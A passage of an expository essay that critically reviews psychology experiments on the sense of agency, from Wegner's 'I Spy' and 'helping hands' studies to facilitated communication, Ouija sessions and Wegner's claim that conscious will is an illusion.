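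This explains the middling ratings better than Wegner and Wheatley do. But one of Reimer's arguments is weak. He says that participants rated neither kind of stop at 0 or 100, but the figures he relies on are averages, which could fall in the middle even if many participants had marked the ends of the scale.

The effect of timing is harder for him to explain. All four forced stops were joint actions, so people who simply sensed their own share of the action should have given similar ratings no matter when they heard the word. Either they pushed more when they had just heard the word, which the check on free stops does not rule out, or the word changed their estimate of how much they had contributed.

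Participants could reasonably have used the word to estimate who had made the stop, because they believed that their partner was hearing different words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person looking for the swan would stop on it one time in 10, and a partner who had heard a different word would do so one time in 50. If the two were otherwise equally likely to have made the stop, the probability that the participant made it is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.02), or about 0.83, by Bayes' rule. A word that comes after the stop cannot have influenced it, and a participant who heard the word half a minute earlier may have given up looking. Sensible guessing would therefore produce the same rise and fall in the ratings.

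This would still be an inference from a thought to authorship, as Wegner's theory holds. But the participants would have been reasoning well from false information the experimenters had given them, and they need not have had any *feeling* of moving the cursor.

Repeating the experiment with more people, a clearer scale and a measure of force could decide between these explanations. More than 25 years later, no direct replication of "I Spy" appears to have been published. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a review, nevertheless calls the original study popular and counts it among "a few empirical studies" that give some support to Wegner's theory.

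Even if the result is sound, it may not apply to ordinary movements, where people have better evidence of who is acting. Knoblich and Repp (2009) find Wegner's account "a bit pessimistic" about the mechanisms that accurately inform people of what they have caused. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, another review, adds that an inference made after the event cannot easily explain sensory attenuation.

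### Showing people the outcome in advance

Participants in "I Spy" had searched for the objects, so they may have felt authorship because they wanted to reach an object, not merely because they had thought of it. In a later study, *On the inference of personal authorship*, Aarts, Custers and Wegner (2005) separated these two explanations by replacing the partner with a computer.

In their game, two grey squares ran around a track of eight tiles in opposite directions. One belonged to the participant and the other to the computer. At a signal the squares vanished, the participant pressed a key as quickly as possible, and one tile turned black. Participants believed that this tile showed where either their own square or the computer's had stopped. They rated how far they had caused the square to stop there, from 1 ("not at all me") to 10 ("absolutely me"). The program had fixed the tile in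 advance, so participants had no control over it. On some trials the same tile flashed for 34 milliseconds just before the signal, but no participant later reported noticing the flashes.

The first experiment, with 53 students, compared the flash with openly telling people which tile to aim for. Ratings rose from 3.51 without advance information to 4.44 with it, and the two kinds of information had similar effects. In a second experiment, with 50 students, a flash raised the average from 4.19 to 5.56. Some of these students saw a longer flash of 68 milliseconds, which several noticed, but the length of the flash made no reliable difference.

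The third experiment, with 44 students, tested whether the flash made people aim for the tile without realising it. Aarts and colleagues varied how far the participant's square would have to travel to reach the flashed tile. Someone aiming for it would have pressed the key earlier or later depending on the distance. Participants did not change their timing, but the flash still raised their ratings, from 3.95 to 5.27.

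This is better evidence for the theory than "I Spy", because the effect appeared three times and participants could not have contributed to the outcome. The effect is still modest. The middle of the scale is 5.5, so the flash moved people from thinking the computer was probably responsible to being more or less undecided. Because the wrong tile never flashed, the experiments cannot show whether ratings rose because the thought matched the outcome or because any flash made people feel more involved.

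*Unconscious modulation of the conscious experience of voluntary control* (Linser and Goschke, 2007) added the missing comparison. In its first experiment, 30 students pressed one of two keys and then saw arrows pointing left or right. Before each key press, other arrows appeared for 30 milliseconds, hidden between two masking patterns. These arrows pointed the same way as the later ones, the opposite way, or both ways at once. After every 40 trials, participants rated how much control they had over the direction of the later arrows, from 0% to 100%. Their ratings were higher when the hidden arrows had pointed the same way as the later ones than when the hidden arrows had pointed the opposite way.

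In the second experiment, 67 students chose freely between the keys and then saw a blue or yellow circle. The keys had no influence on the colour. This time the hidden stimulus was a word, and participants again reported more control when it named the circle's colour. Average control ratings stayed below 35% in both experiments, so people thought they had little control even when the stimulus matched.

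Linser and Goschke concluded that a thought need not be conscious to affect the sense of control. After the second experiment, they tested how well people could identify the hidden words and split the participants at the median score. The 30 people in the lower group identified 37% of the words correctly, compared with 33% for guessing, and a matching word affected them about as much as it did the others.

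Sorting people after the event like this is risky because each person's score came from only 33 trials and so depended heavily on luck. Someone who could identify 45% of the words would score 37% or lower about one time in five, and would then count as unaware. *Regressive research* reviews how widely researchers on unconscious perception have selected trials or items in a similar way. The objection applies less to the first experiment, where Linser and Goschke excluded only the two people who said they had identified the arrows. The others identified 50.8% correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

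A later team ran new versions of both experiments and set the visibility of the stimuli in advance instead of sorting participants afterwards. With words, a match affected ratings of control only when people could see the words. With arrows, neither a match nor visibility made a reliable difference. Nearly 40% of ratings were exactly 0%, or "no control", so in many cases there was no illusion. The evidence that *unconscious* thoughts can create a sense of control is therefore weak, although conscious ones may still do so.

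Huys and colleagues published another negative result in 2020. In *Modulation of Reaction Times and Sense of Agency via Subliminal Priming*, a small arrow appeared for either 16.6 or 200 milliseconds before a larger arrow that showed people which key to press. The small arrow affected how quickly they responded but not their judgements of agency. This result is less relevant than it looks because the small arrow primed the action, whereas Linser and Goschke's arrows and words primed the outcome.

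Hints about the action have also produced mixed results. According to *From action intentions to action effects*, Wenke and colleagues also showed people hidden arrows before they pressed a key, and these did alter the sense of agency. The arrows seem to have done this by making the action easier or harder to select, since they did not make the outcome any more predictable.

*You should read this!* (2013) reports an experiment in which participants saw the word "left" or "right", pressed whichever of two buttons they liked, and heard a tone. When the word appeared too briefly for them to notice, they felt less responsible for the tone if they had pressed the button it didn't name. The effect reversed when they could read the word, so that they felt less responsible if they had pressed the button it named.

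Wegner's theory can accommodate this, because a visible "left" is a rival cause and breaks exclusivity. But the students in "I Spy" heard "swan" clearly, and it seems to have raised their ratings. Perhaps "left" comes across as an order, while "swan" was supposed to be a distraction. The theory does not predict when people will treat a thought prompted by someone else as their own and when they will treat it as outside influence.

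### Hexes and basketball

Pronin, Wegner and colleagues, in *Everyday Magical Powers*, extended the idea to events that participants could not plausibly have caused. In the first study, 36 people each played a "witch doctor" and stuck five pins into a doll that represented a confederate, who then reported a slight headache. For half the participants, the confederate had first made himself unpleasant by arriving ten minutes late in a T-shirt that read "Stupid people shouldn't breed", tossing a crumpled form towards the bin, missing, and leaving it on the floor.

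Participants who had met the unpleasant version of the man took more responsibility for his headache, 3.94 against 2.02 on a nine-point scale. Both figures are below the middle of the scale, which was marked "somewhat". The measure also combines answers to three questions, one of which asked how much participants felt they had *tried* to harm him. Someone who disliked the man could give a higher answer to that question without believing in curses.

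The man's rudeness could have made participants dislike him as well as think ill of him, so Pronin and colleagues ran a second version with 61 students and no rudeness. They told some students to think about a woman's "worst possible fate" and others to think about what she might be like. The first group again took more responsibility for her headache (3.94 against 2.76). They also felt guiltier, whereas the participants who had cursed the rude man did not.

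Pronin and colleagues excluded nine students who saw through the deception and eight whose thoughts had not matched the instructions. The second exclusion is questionable for much the same reason as Linser and Goschke's sorting. Students who reported no negative thoughts despite the malevolent instructions may have taken the exercise least seriously, and removing them could have raised that group's average.

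In the basketball study, 102 students worked in pairs, with one as the spectator and the other as the witness. Both watched a confederate throw a toy ball at a basket eight times. He wore a blindfold that he could secretly see through, and made 5.4 shots on average. Before each shot, the spectator pictured either the ball going in or the player lifting a dumbbell. The witness had read the spectator's instructions but only watched.

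On a seven-point scale, participants rated the spectator's influence on the successful shots at 2.38 on average when the spectator had pictured success and 1.63 when the spectator had pictured the dumbbell. A score of 1 meant "not at all", so hardly anyone can have believed firmly that visualisation worked. But the difference was statistically clearer than the one in "I Spy", F(1,92) = 11.45, and witnesses' ratings did not differ reliably from the spectators' own. This agreement fits Wegner's claim that people work out authorship as they work out other causes, since onlookers with the same information reached much the same conclusion. It also makes the spectators' ratings poor evidence of a feeling of agency, because the witnesses gave similar ratings without having such a feeling to report.

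## Can people feel control over someone else's hands?

In the basketball study, spectators took a little credit for another person's throws while only watching. In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman used a pantomime known as "helping hands", in which one person supplies the arms for another, to test whether people would feel that they controlled those arms. They called a feeling of control over another person's movements *vicarious agency*.

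### Borrowed arms

The participant wears gloves, headphones and a smock and faces a full-length mirror, with her own arms out of sight at her sides. A helper in similar gloves stands right behind her and reaches forward through the sleeves of the smock. A sheet of cardboard at the back of the smock hides the helper's face. Whether the participant looks in the mirror or down at herself, she sees the helper's arms where hers would normally be. The helper then waves, gives the OK sign, or holds up a hand with the fingers spread.

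The helper follows spoken instructions over headphones, and the experimenters decide whether the participant hears the instructions too. If she does, she thinks of each movement just before it happens, which meets Wegner's conditions of priority and consistency. Exclusivity fails because she knows that someone is standing behind her. The comparator model also predicts that she will feel no control, since she has sent her arms no command.

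The first experiment used 33 pairs of students, with one student in each pair as the participant and the other as the helper. Sixteen participants heard the tape, which lasted three and a half minutes and contained 26 instructions, and 17 heard nothing. Afterwards, the participants rated how much control they had felt over the arms' movements and how much they had felt they were consciously willing the arms to move, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The two ratings averaged together were 3.00 for those who heard the instructions and 2.05 for those who did not.

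Participants also rated how much the arms looked like their own (4.25 with instructions, 3.82 without) and felt like their own (3.25 with, 2.76 without). Neither difference was statistically reliable, and Wegner and colleagues concluded that the instructions changed the sense of control but not body ownership. But with 33 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real change of half a point, and ownership did rise in later versions.

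The published figures for control also appear inconsistent. The paper reports a test statistic t, the gap between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that gap, of 2.68, which would arise by chance about once in 100 times. But the printed standard deviations, 1.09 and 1.61, imply a t of about 1.97, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. A copying error seems more likely than a wrong result, because 1.61 also appears a few lines earlier for a different rating by the same group. A standard deviation of about 0.94 would give the reported t, and the comparable groups in the next two experiments had standard deviations of 0.87 and 0.96.

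### Wrong instructions and a rubber band

In the second experiment, with 137 students, an experimenter played the helper and a third group heard instructions that did not match the movements. Felt control averaged 2.46 with matching instructions, 1.74 with none and 1.77 with wrong ones. Hearing instructions therefore raised the ratings only when they matched the movements. Aarts and colleagues' game with the tiles had left open whether just hearing instructions would be enough. Wrong instructions did not lower ratings compared with silence, but those ratings were already near the bottom of the scale. Students did find the arms more annoying with wrong instructions than with silence (3.31 against 2.07).

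This experiment also measured a response that did not depend on what people said. The helper snapped a rubber band hard against their own wrist, once before the series of movements and once after. Electrodes on the participant's fingers recorded skin conductance, which rises when a person is startled or aroused. All three groups reacted about equally to the first snap. At the second, participants who had heard matching instructions reacted as strongly as before (0.043 on an index of the rise in conductance), while the reaction fell to 0.018 in the group that had heard no instructions and 0.002 in the group that had heard wrong ones.

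Wegner and colleagues suggest that people with matching instructions came to feel some empathy with the arms, so the snap still bothered them. But the reaction was almost unrelated to how much control people reported, with a correlation of .05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with how well people felt they could anticipate the movements was slightly higher, at .25. Attention would explain that correlation just as well as empathy, because someone who has heard each movement announced and then watched it happen may still be watching closely when the band snaps. Wegner and colleagues' main test compared the matching group with the other two combined, and they report no separate test against silence.

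The effect of the instructions on the skin response disappeared when Wegner and colleagues adjusted statistically for both the control and anticipation ratings. They consider this consistent with their explanation, but not proof of it. The result is weak support because the anticipation rating largely reflects which group a person was in, so adjusting for it would shrink the difference between groups whatever caused that difference.

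### Timing and the participant's own movements

The third experiment divided 123 students among six conditions. Some heard each instruction three seconds before the helper did, some at the same time, and some three seconds after, when the movement was usually over. Two other groups heard the instructions at the same time as the helper and moved their own hidden hands, one making a small version of each gesture and the other tapping their legs.

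| What participants heard and did | People | Could anticipate the arms | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 21 | 2.38 | 1.82 |
| Instructions 3 seconds late | 21 | 2.48 | 1.71 |
| Instructions at the same time | 21 | 4.48 | 2.02 |
| Instructions 3 seconds early | 22 | 5.77 | 2.55 |
| Same time, copying the gesture | 18 | 5.17 | 2.87 |
| Same time, tapping their legs | 20 | 5.45 | 2.32 |

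Participants who heard the instructions late felt no more control than those who heard none, as the condition of priority requires. Wegner and colleagues then pooled the four groups that heard instructions in time and found that they felt clearly more control than the two groups that did not, F(1,117) = 10.69.

However, the condition that repeats the earlier experiments, with simultaneous instructions and no movement, averaged 2.02, against 1.82 for silence. A gap of 0.2 between groups of 21 could easily be chance. The groups are too small to distinguish this gap from the 0.72 in the second experiment, so it doesn't contradict that result, but it doesn't replicate it either. The pooled result doesn't depend only on the people who copied the gestures, though. Without them, the published averages still differ by about half a point, which is hard to attribute to chance.

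Wegner and colleagues added movements because some participants in the first two experiments had twitched along under the smock. These participants may have felt control over the arms because they felt their own hands doing the same thing. Participants who copied the movements on purpose gave the highest ratings, so felt movement evidently contributes. To find out whether it was necessary, the researchers compared the leg-tappers with the groups that had no timely instructions. The tappers reported more control, 2.32 against 1.76, but the difference just missed significance (p = .06). The claim in the paper's summary that copying was "not essential" is based on that comparison. The tappers also moved each time they heard an instruction, so they still felt their hands do something at about the moment the arms moved.

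### How much control is a 3?

Average ratings of felt control in the three experiments ranged from 1.71 to 3.00, on a scale whose midpoint is 4. Nobody rated movements of their own arms on the same scale, so there is no direct benchmark, but people would probably rate ordinary waving well above 3.

Wegner and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings were generally low, which they attribute to exclusivity, since the real owner of the arms was standing right there. They also write that participants "no doubt knew that they could not control the arms" and must have answered in an "as if" spirit, so the ratings were not false claims. If the experimenters had asked outright who made the arms wave, everyone would presumably have said the helper. If the ratings reflect anything beyond politeness, it is a faint feeling of agency that the participants' own judgement contradicts.

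Later descriptions can turn this difference between 3.00 and 2.05 into a difference between having agency and not having it. In *Measuring embodiment*, a review of ways to assess artificial limbs, Segil, Roldan and Graczyk (2022) write that participants who know the next action "experience agency over the observed movements" and that those who don't know it "do not experience agency".

### Older people, rubber hands and synaesthetes

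Most of the later versions come from Goldsmiths, University of London. In these, the participant sits, the experimenter puts one arm at a time through a curtain, and every participant receives both matching and mismatching instructions. Each condition consists of 16 gestures, performed three times with each hand.

Cioffi, Cocchini and colleagues used this version to compare younger and older adults in *Ageing and agency* (2017). In their first experiment, with 14 people in each group, the younger adults' ratings of control averaged 3.36 when instruction and gesture matched and 1.39 when they did not. The older adults, whose average age was 64, gave average ratings of 1.71 and 1.04. A second experiment with 35 new people produced nearly the same results (3.22 and 1.25 for the younger group, 1.76 and 1.03 for the older). Ratings of ownership followed the same pattern in both experiments.

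The second experiment also measured how well people could sense their own bodies. With their eyes closed, older participants were better at placing one index finger as a mirror image of the other, missing by an average of 3.2 centimetres compared with 4.3 for younger participants. They also counted their heartbeats more accurately. Cioffi and colleagues suggest that older people have more reliable internal signals and so give outside cues less weight, as cue integration would predict. However, they report only that the groups differed. Their case would be much stronger if they had shown that the individuals with the best sense of their own hands felt the least control over the experimenter's.

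In *Synchronous stimulation in the rubber hand illusion task boosts the subsequent sense*, Cioffi, Hackett and Moore ran the rubber hand task before the helping hands task. An experimenter used paintbrushes to stroke a visible rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand for two minutes, either in time with each other or out of time. Stroking in time makes many people report that the rubber hand feels like part of their body. Thirty people did the helping hands task after each kind of stroking, a week apart, with the same red gloves on every hand, rubber or real.

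Matching instructions raised ownership of the experimenter's arm more when the stroking was in time. The gap between matching and mismatching instructions was 2.23 points after stroking in time and 1.43 after stroking out of time. The gaps for control, 2.63 and 2.40, did not differ reliably (p = .098). The paper treats this as evidence that ownership and agency are partly independent. They may be, but a p of .098 from 30 people is not good evidence that stroking had no effect on the gap in control, and the paper does not test whether the effect on ownership was larger than the effect on control.

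Cioffi, Banissy and Moore, in *'Am I moving?'*, tried the task on eight people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched. The synaesthetes reported more control than eight people without it when the instructions matched, and more ownership whether or not they matched. Moore, Tang and Cioffi (2020), in *Schizotypy and the vicarious experience of agency*, found the basic effect again in 53 people. It was somewhat larger in those who reported more unusual perceptions, such as seeing things that others cannot (a correlation of .31). The correlation with delusional ideas was .24 and not significant, but the two correlations are so close that there is little reason to think only unusual perceptions matter.

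*Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* (van der Weiden, Porcu and Liepelt, 2022) reports a German version of the experiment without the mirror. A confederate sat behind the participant, with the confederate's left arm sticking out from under a shared black cloth next to the participant's own right arm. Among 48 people, those who heard the confederate's real instructions scored 3.71 for agency, and those who heard wrong ones scored 2.35. The replication is weaker than it looks because the score averages four questions, one of which asks how well participants could predict the arm's movements. People who knew the instructions could do so, and that alone would have widened the gap.

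The two people then shared a reaction-time task in which each responded to a different shape. People are usually a little faster when their shape appears on their own side of the screen, but this effect typically vanishes when a person does their half of the task alone. Psychologists use it to gauge how far people take a partner's actions into account. The effect was about 10 milliseconds here, and the earlier instructions did not reliably change it. By the end, the two groups' agency scores no longer differed reliably, mainly because the score of the group that had heard wrong instructions rose from 1.9 to 3.0. The confederate's responses were entirely predictable during the task, so the prediction question may account for some of that rise too.

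Van der Weiden and colleagues say that many other studies have conceptually replicated vicarious agency. Their list includes the experiments with squares and arrows by Aarts and by Linser and Goschke, which concern outcomes on a screen rather than another person's limbs.

### Do participants just say what the experimenter expects?

A person who hears "wave hello", watches an arm wave and is then asked how much control she felt may well assume from the question that the answer can't be "none".

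Wegner and colleagues addressed the worry that participants gave the ratings they thought the experimenters wanted. After the first experiment they asked participants what they thought the study was about, and no one could state the hypothesis. But people can sense which way a rating ought to go without being able to state a hypothesis. The researchers also cited the skin response, arguing that people can't easily produce one to please an experimenter. That response was unrelated to felt control, though, so it can't be used to confirm the ratings of control.

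The design itself offers better protection, because each participant experienced only one condition and had nothing to compare it with. The Goldsmiths version lacks this protection. Everyone there heard dozens of instructions that matched and dozens that didn't, so it must have been fairly obvious what the experimenter was varying. The gap in younger adults' ratings was also much larger, about 2 points compared with 0.7 to 0.95 in the first two mirror experiments. The repetition may have strengthened the feeling, or people may have worked out what the difference was supposed to be.

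Cioffi and colleagues used the question about anticipating the arm's movements to check for this sort of bias. Older and younger people answered it similarly, so older people were not simply choosing lower numbers on every question. However, because that question was a sensible one, younger people might still be more willing to play along with absurd questions.

Expectations could also change what people feel, not just what they say. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*, argue that some people can produce an experience because the situation seems to call for it, without noticing that they are doing so. The researchers measured this ability by how strongly people respond to hypnotic suggestions. Among 353 people who tried the rubber hand illusion, those who were more hypnotisable reported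 a stronger illusion, and hypnotisability accounted for about 9% of the variation in their reports. It also predicted, much more weakly, how far people misjudged the position of their hidden hand, so suggestion may affect measures other than ratings of the illusion.

Nobody in that study did the helping-hands task, but the study makes the mirror-touch result look less secure. In another of the researchers' samples, more hypnotisable people were more likely to report feeling touches they saw on someone else. The eight synaesthetes may have felt more control over the experimenter's arm because they were unusually responsive to suggestion.

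One finding supports the case for vicarious agency. Hypnotisable people also gave higher ratings when the brushes were out of time, and among the 124 people who had been told nothing about what to expect, hypnotisability showed no relation to the *difference* in ratings between the two kinds of stroking. The case for vicarious agency depends on a similar difference, between matching instructions and none or wrong ones. If suggestible people just give higher ratings in every condition, suggestibility does not explain that difference. But the estimate was too imprecise to exclude a relation. The same people also expected the illusion more from stroking in time than from stroking out of time, so expectation could have produced the difference in their ratings even if hypnotisability played no part. Lush and colleagues tried to settle this by telling some participants to expect the illusion when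 the brushes were out of time, but their expectations did not shift as planned.

A simpler test would be to describe helping hands to people who have never done it and ask them to predict their ratings. If people who had only read about the mirror and the smock also predicted about 3 with instructions and 2 without, the ratings alone could not show that anyone had felt control over the arms. Reader (2022) examined such expectations for the rubber hand illusion in *What Do Participants Expect to Experience in the Rubber Hand Illusion?*

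## Why do people sometimes disown what they did?

In the helping-hands experiments, people took a little credit for movements that someone else made. False disowning, the opposite error, can go much further. Hundreds of people have typed messages, some of them long and personal, and sincerely believed that a disabled person was writing them.

### Typing for someone else

Rosemary Crossley, a teacher, devised facilitated communication for people who had difficulty communicating because of autism, cerebral palsy or another disability. A facilitator holds the person's hand at a keyboard, supports the typing finger and helps draw the arm back. The method required facilitators not to influence the typing. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) recount that people who had never spoken then seemed to produce sentences and even lengthy reports.

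A tester can find out who is writing by showing the disabled person something the facilitator can't see and asking the pair to type what it is. *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication* (Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues, 1993) tested nine facilitators this way with the 12 people in a residential autism programme who seemed best at the technique. Sometimes only the disabled person saw a picture of a familiar object, and sometimes both people saw pictures, which could be the same or different. When the pictures differed, every correct name the pairs typed was for the picture the facilitator had seen. *Clever Hands* says the test used questions played over headphones, but the 1993 paper's abstract describes pictures.

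*Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an article on a website critical of the technique, adds that 180 trials produced no clear correct response to the disabled person's picture. (That count presumably leaves out trials on which both people saw the same picture.) The facilitators believed firmly in the method. They had told their clients that the main purpose of the study was to show others that it was real, and they were devastated by the results.

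Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people with autism before and after 20 hours of training, using facilitators who could neither see nor hear the questions. Some facilitators had reported new abilities during the training, but none appeared in the tests. In *Facilitated communication and authorship*, Schlosser, Balandin and colleagues (2014) reviewed the experiments and found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". In *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018) looked for later tests of authorship and found none.

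One dissenting paper, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, reports traces of both the client's and the facilitator's style in facilitated writing and calls the process co-creation. Clients may influence the typing a little. But the paper acknowledges that its method can't show who supplied the content, and a client who was supplying it should have been able to name a familiar object.

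The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) argues that professional bodies are wrong to presume that none of these messages are the users' own words, and it fears for non-speaking people's right to communicate. This presumption would be a serious injustice to anyone who really was writing the messages, but a test with hidden pictures is the best way for such a person to prove that they wrote them.

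The technique has done serious harm. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's 2018 position statement, *Facilitated Communication*, lists false allegations of sexual abuse and delays in getting help that works among the harms. In Michigan, a false accusation typed through a facilitator put the Wendrow parents in jail and their two autistic children in foster care, according to Time's *A Controversial Autism Therapy Unravels a Family*. The family later won more than $6 million in lawsuits, according to The Conversation's *It's time to stop exposing people to the dangers of facilitated communication*.

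Methods related to facilitated communication are still used. The National Autism Center regards Spelling to Communicate and the Rapid Prompting Method as contemporary versions of it. *The assisted spelling technique* (The Star, July 2026) described a method that still inspires hope, though scientists remain unconvinced.

Two things might explain how a facilitator could type whole sentences without knowing it. The client's hand was adding its own weight and movement, so what the facilitator felt may not have matched what her forward model predicted. Or she may have felt nothing unusual but credited the client because she thought the client could write. In that case, Wegner's condition of exclusivity would not be met, because she believed the typing had another possible cause.

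### A partner who heard no questions

A facilitator produces sensible answers without meaning to, and then attributes them to somebody else. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow treated these as separate and called the second *action projection*.

In one experiment, 64 Harvard students were asked to answer yes-or-no questions at random. They got 82% of the easy questions right (such as whether a triangle has three sides) and 54% of the hard ones. Misunderstanding probably explains some of this, because another group got only 64% of the easy questions right after a longer explanation of randomness. But effort didn't seem to help. In a second experiment, students who could win $50 for the most random answers got 64% of all the questions right, but estimated that they had got 52%.

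Next, 19 students acted as facilitators. Each rested two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and a confederate of the experimenters laid two fingers on top. The experimenter presented facilitated communication as effective and told the confederate not to press anything. The participant's job was to sense, from tiny muscle movements, which key the confederate wanted to press. Both wore headphones. The participant heard 50 questions, but the confederate heard only question numbers and prompts to answer, and so had no answers to convey.

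Participants got 87% of the easy questions right. They then marked a line to show who had influenced the answers, from 100% themselves to 100% the confederate. On average, they attributed 36% of the influence to the confederate. Six of the 19 attributed more than half to the confederate, and nobody attributed zero.

Two more experiments varied what participants believed and whether the confederate touched them.

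| Set-up | Easy questions right | Influence credited to the confederate |
|---|---|---|
| Touching, first experiment | 87% | 36% |
| Touching, after a film supporting the technique | 82% (both films) | 41% |
| Touching, after a film debunking it | 82% (both films) | 24% |
| Touching, last experiment | 92% | 43% |
| Not touching, last experiment | 94% | 32% |

The comparison between the films is the strongest result. The experimenters randomly assigned 66 students to the films and kept everything about the fingers and keys the same, so the difference in credit must have come from what the students believed. Those who saw the supportive film were also more inclined to say they had felt a pulse in the other person's finger just before they responded (4.82 against 3.56 on a nine-point scale).

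People still credited the confederate with 24% after the debunking film, which Wegner and colleagues find noteworthy. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the experimenter told those students after the film that the technique might work with people who had no disability.

In the condition without touching, the confederate sat facing away from the screen, and participants imagined being that person. Only their own fingers were on the keys, so each press should have felt exactly as predicted, yet they still attributed 32% of the influence to the confederate. A failure of prediction can't easily explain this. The share was 43% with touching, so touching may have added something, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

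The word "influence" makes these percentages hard to interpret. Half of the 50 questions were about the confederate personally, such as "Are you a vegetarian?" A participant who guessed from the confederate's appearance could fairly say that the confederate had influenced the answer. Hypothetically, someone who credited the confederate with 60% of the influence on the personal questions and 5% on the rest would average about 32%, despite disowning little. Participants gave only one rating for the whole session, so their ratings for the easy questions can't be separated out.

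The accuracy figures have a similar weakness. Participants were trying to give the confederate's answers, and almost anyone would assume that another student knows how many months are in a year. The experimenters tried to remove this assumption by telling some participants that the confederate would hear the questions only subliminally. This didn't reduce the number of correct answers, but those participants still tended to assume that the confederate knew the answers (5.73 on the nine-point scale, against 7.59 for the others).

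So belief in a capable partner can be enough to make people give up some of the credit for their own answers, though the experiments don't establish how much. Most of the students still claimed most of the credit, whereas real facilitators disowned entire messages. Wegner and colleagues suggest that feedback explains part of this difference. A facilitator sees sensible words appear on the screen, which strengthens her belief that the client is writing, while the students never learned whether their answers were right.

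People can also attribute their own contribution to an animal. In 1904 the trainer Wilhelm von Osten exhibited Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Von Osten unknowingly leaned forward when someone asked a question and straightened up when Hans had tapped enough times, and the horse responded to these movements. He vehemently denied influencing Hans, even after an investigator explained to him how he was doing it.

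### Two people and a Ouija board

Ouija players rest their hands on a planchette, a small pointer that slides around a board printed with letters and numbers. They ask a question, the planchette spells an answer, and the players often feel that neither of them moved it. In *Predictive minds in Ouija board sessions*, Andersen, Nielbo and colleagues (2018) ask how players manage to spell anything if they lose their sense of agency because they can't predict the planchette.

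The researchers recruited 40 people in pairs at a Ouija conference and fitted them with eye trackers. Each pair used the board as they normally would for about ten minutes, and also deliberately spelled "Baltimore". The researchers counted a player as predicting a letter if the player looked at it before the planchette reached it. After discarding poor recordings and one-word replies such as "yes", they had 143 Ouija answers. Of these, 67 made sense, such as "Henry" in reply to a request for a name, and 76 did not, such as "stacw".

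Individual players had a 37.9% lower chance of predicting each letter in the Ouija session than when spelling on purpose. The gap shrank to 21.3% when the researchers counted only the answers that made sense. In those answers, the chance of predicting a letter rose by about 5% with each further letter. In the Ouija session, at least one player in each pair predicted the next letter about as often as individuals did when spelling on purpose.

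Andersen and colleagues conclude that an answer emerges from the two players together. The first letters may be more or less accidental, but each one narrows the choice of words. Once the planchette has been to H, E and N, either player may think of "Henry" and look towards the R, and slight pushes from one or both could move the planchette there. Neither player has planned the word, and each has felt the planchette move to letters they didn't expect.

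This account is plausible, but the eye movements don't establish it. Players knew "Baltimore" in advance, so it was bound to be easier to predict than an answer they had yet to see. The trackers also didn't record who pushed, and a player might have looked at the R because the planchette was already heading there. And a pair has two chances to anticipate each letter, so if each player independently anticipates half of the letters, between them they will anticipate three-quarters.

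Players who believed the Ouija board could contact spirits were more likely to report that the planchette moved on its own (a correlation of .53) and less likely to report pushing it deliberately (−.46). Those who attributed its answers to the players' subconscious tended to say that the other person had pushed and, to a lesser extent, that they had pushed too. These correlations can't show whether the belief came first, since an eerie session could make someone believe in spirits.

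Sensory attenuation makes people's own presses feel weaker, which may help explain why sceptics blamed their partners. Andersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Shergill and colleagues in which two people took turns pressing on each other's hands, each told to match the force they had just felt. The force escalated rapidly. Two Ouija players who push equally hard could likewise each feel that the other is pushing harder.

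Failing to predict the planchette's movements and believing that someone or something else caused them probably both contribute to the Ouija effect. Shared control makes the planchette less predictable for each player, and it also means that someone else could be moving it. The study doesn't show how much each factor contributes, because it didn't test whether the players who predicted fewer letters also felt less agency.

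### Anarchic hand, delusions of control and hypnosis

In anarchic hand, a person's hand seems to act by itself, often against their wishes. Wegner and Wheatley, who call the condition alien hand syndrome, cite Banks and colleagues' description of a woman whose left hand groped for nearby objects, picked at her clothes and grasped her throat while she slept. She slept with the arm tied down. She never denied that the hand was hers, but she spoke of it as if it had a will of its own.

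She didn't think anyone else was moving the hand, so belief in a rival cause doesn't explain this well. Failed prediction is a better explanation, but it needs adjusting. Her brain sent the commands, so it should have been able to predict the movements, but they matched nothing she intended. It also isn't clear that she was mistaken. If she couldn't stop the hand by intending to, she didn't control it, whereas a facilitator could have typed something else.

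In delusions of control, some people with schizophrenia attribute their actions to an outside person or entity. A faulty forward model could make their own movements feel foreign, so failed prediction better explains how this starts. But it doesn't explain why anyone would settle on a particular controller instead of concluding that something was wrong with their arm. The belief in a rival cause may be an attempt to make sense of the strange feeling, and could then strengthen it. In facilitated communication, by contrast, the facilitator already believes that the other person is writing the message.

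Hypnosis looks more like facilitated communication. A person who hears that her arm is getting lighter may lift it and feel that it rose by itself. Her muscles lift it and nothing interferes with the movement, so there is no obvious reason for the prediction to fail. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that hypnosis weakens the apparent link between thought and action. On their own theory, however, the suggestion should make the movement feel *more* willed, because it puts a matching thought in her mind just before she moves. The most likely reason it doesn't is that the hypnotist is a rival cause. If so, the hypnotist has much the same role as the confederate who sat facing away from the screen. Neither moves anything, but a person who believes that the hypnotist or the confederate could be responsible may no longer feel fully responsible herself.

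## Do these errors show that conscious will is an illusion?

In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), Wegner argued that the cases in which people falsely claim or disown actions have implications for all actions, including ordinary ones. By "conscious will" he mainly meant the feeling of willing what one does, which is close to what other psychologists call the sense of agency. Near the end of the book, he writes that it seems to all of us that we have conscious will and cause what we do, but that it is "ultimately accurate to call all this an illusion".

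### The argument

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People sometimes feel that they willed something they did not cause.
2. People sometimes cause something without feeling that they willed it.
3. Since the feeling and the causing can each occur without the other, separate systems in the mind produce them.
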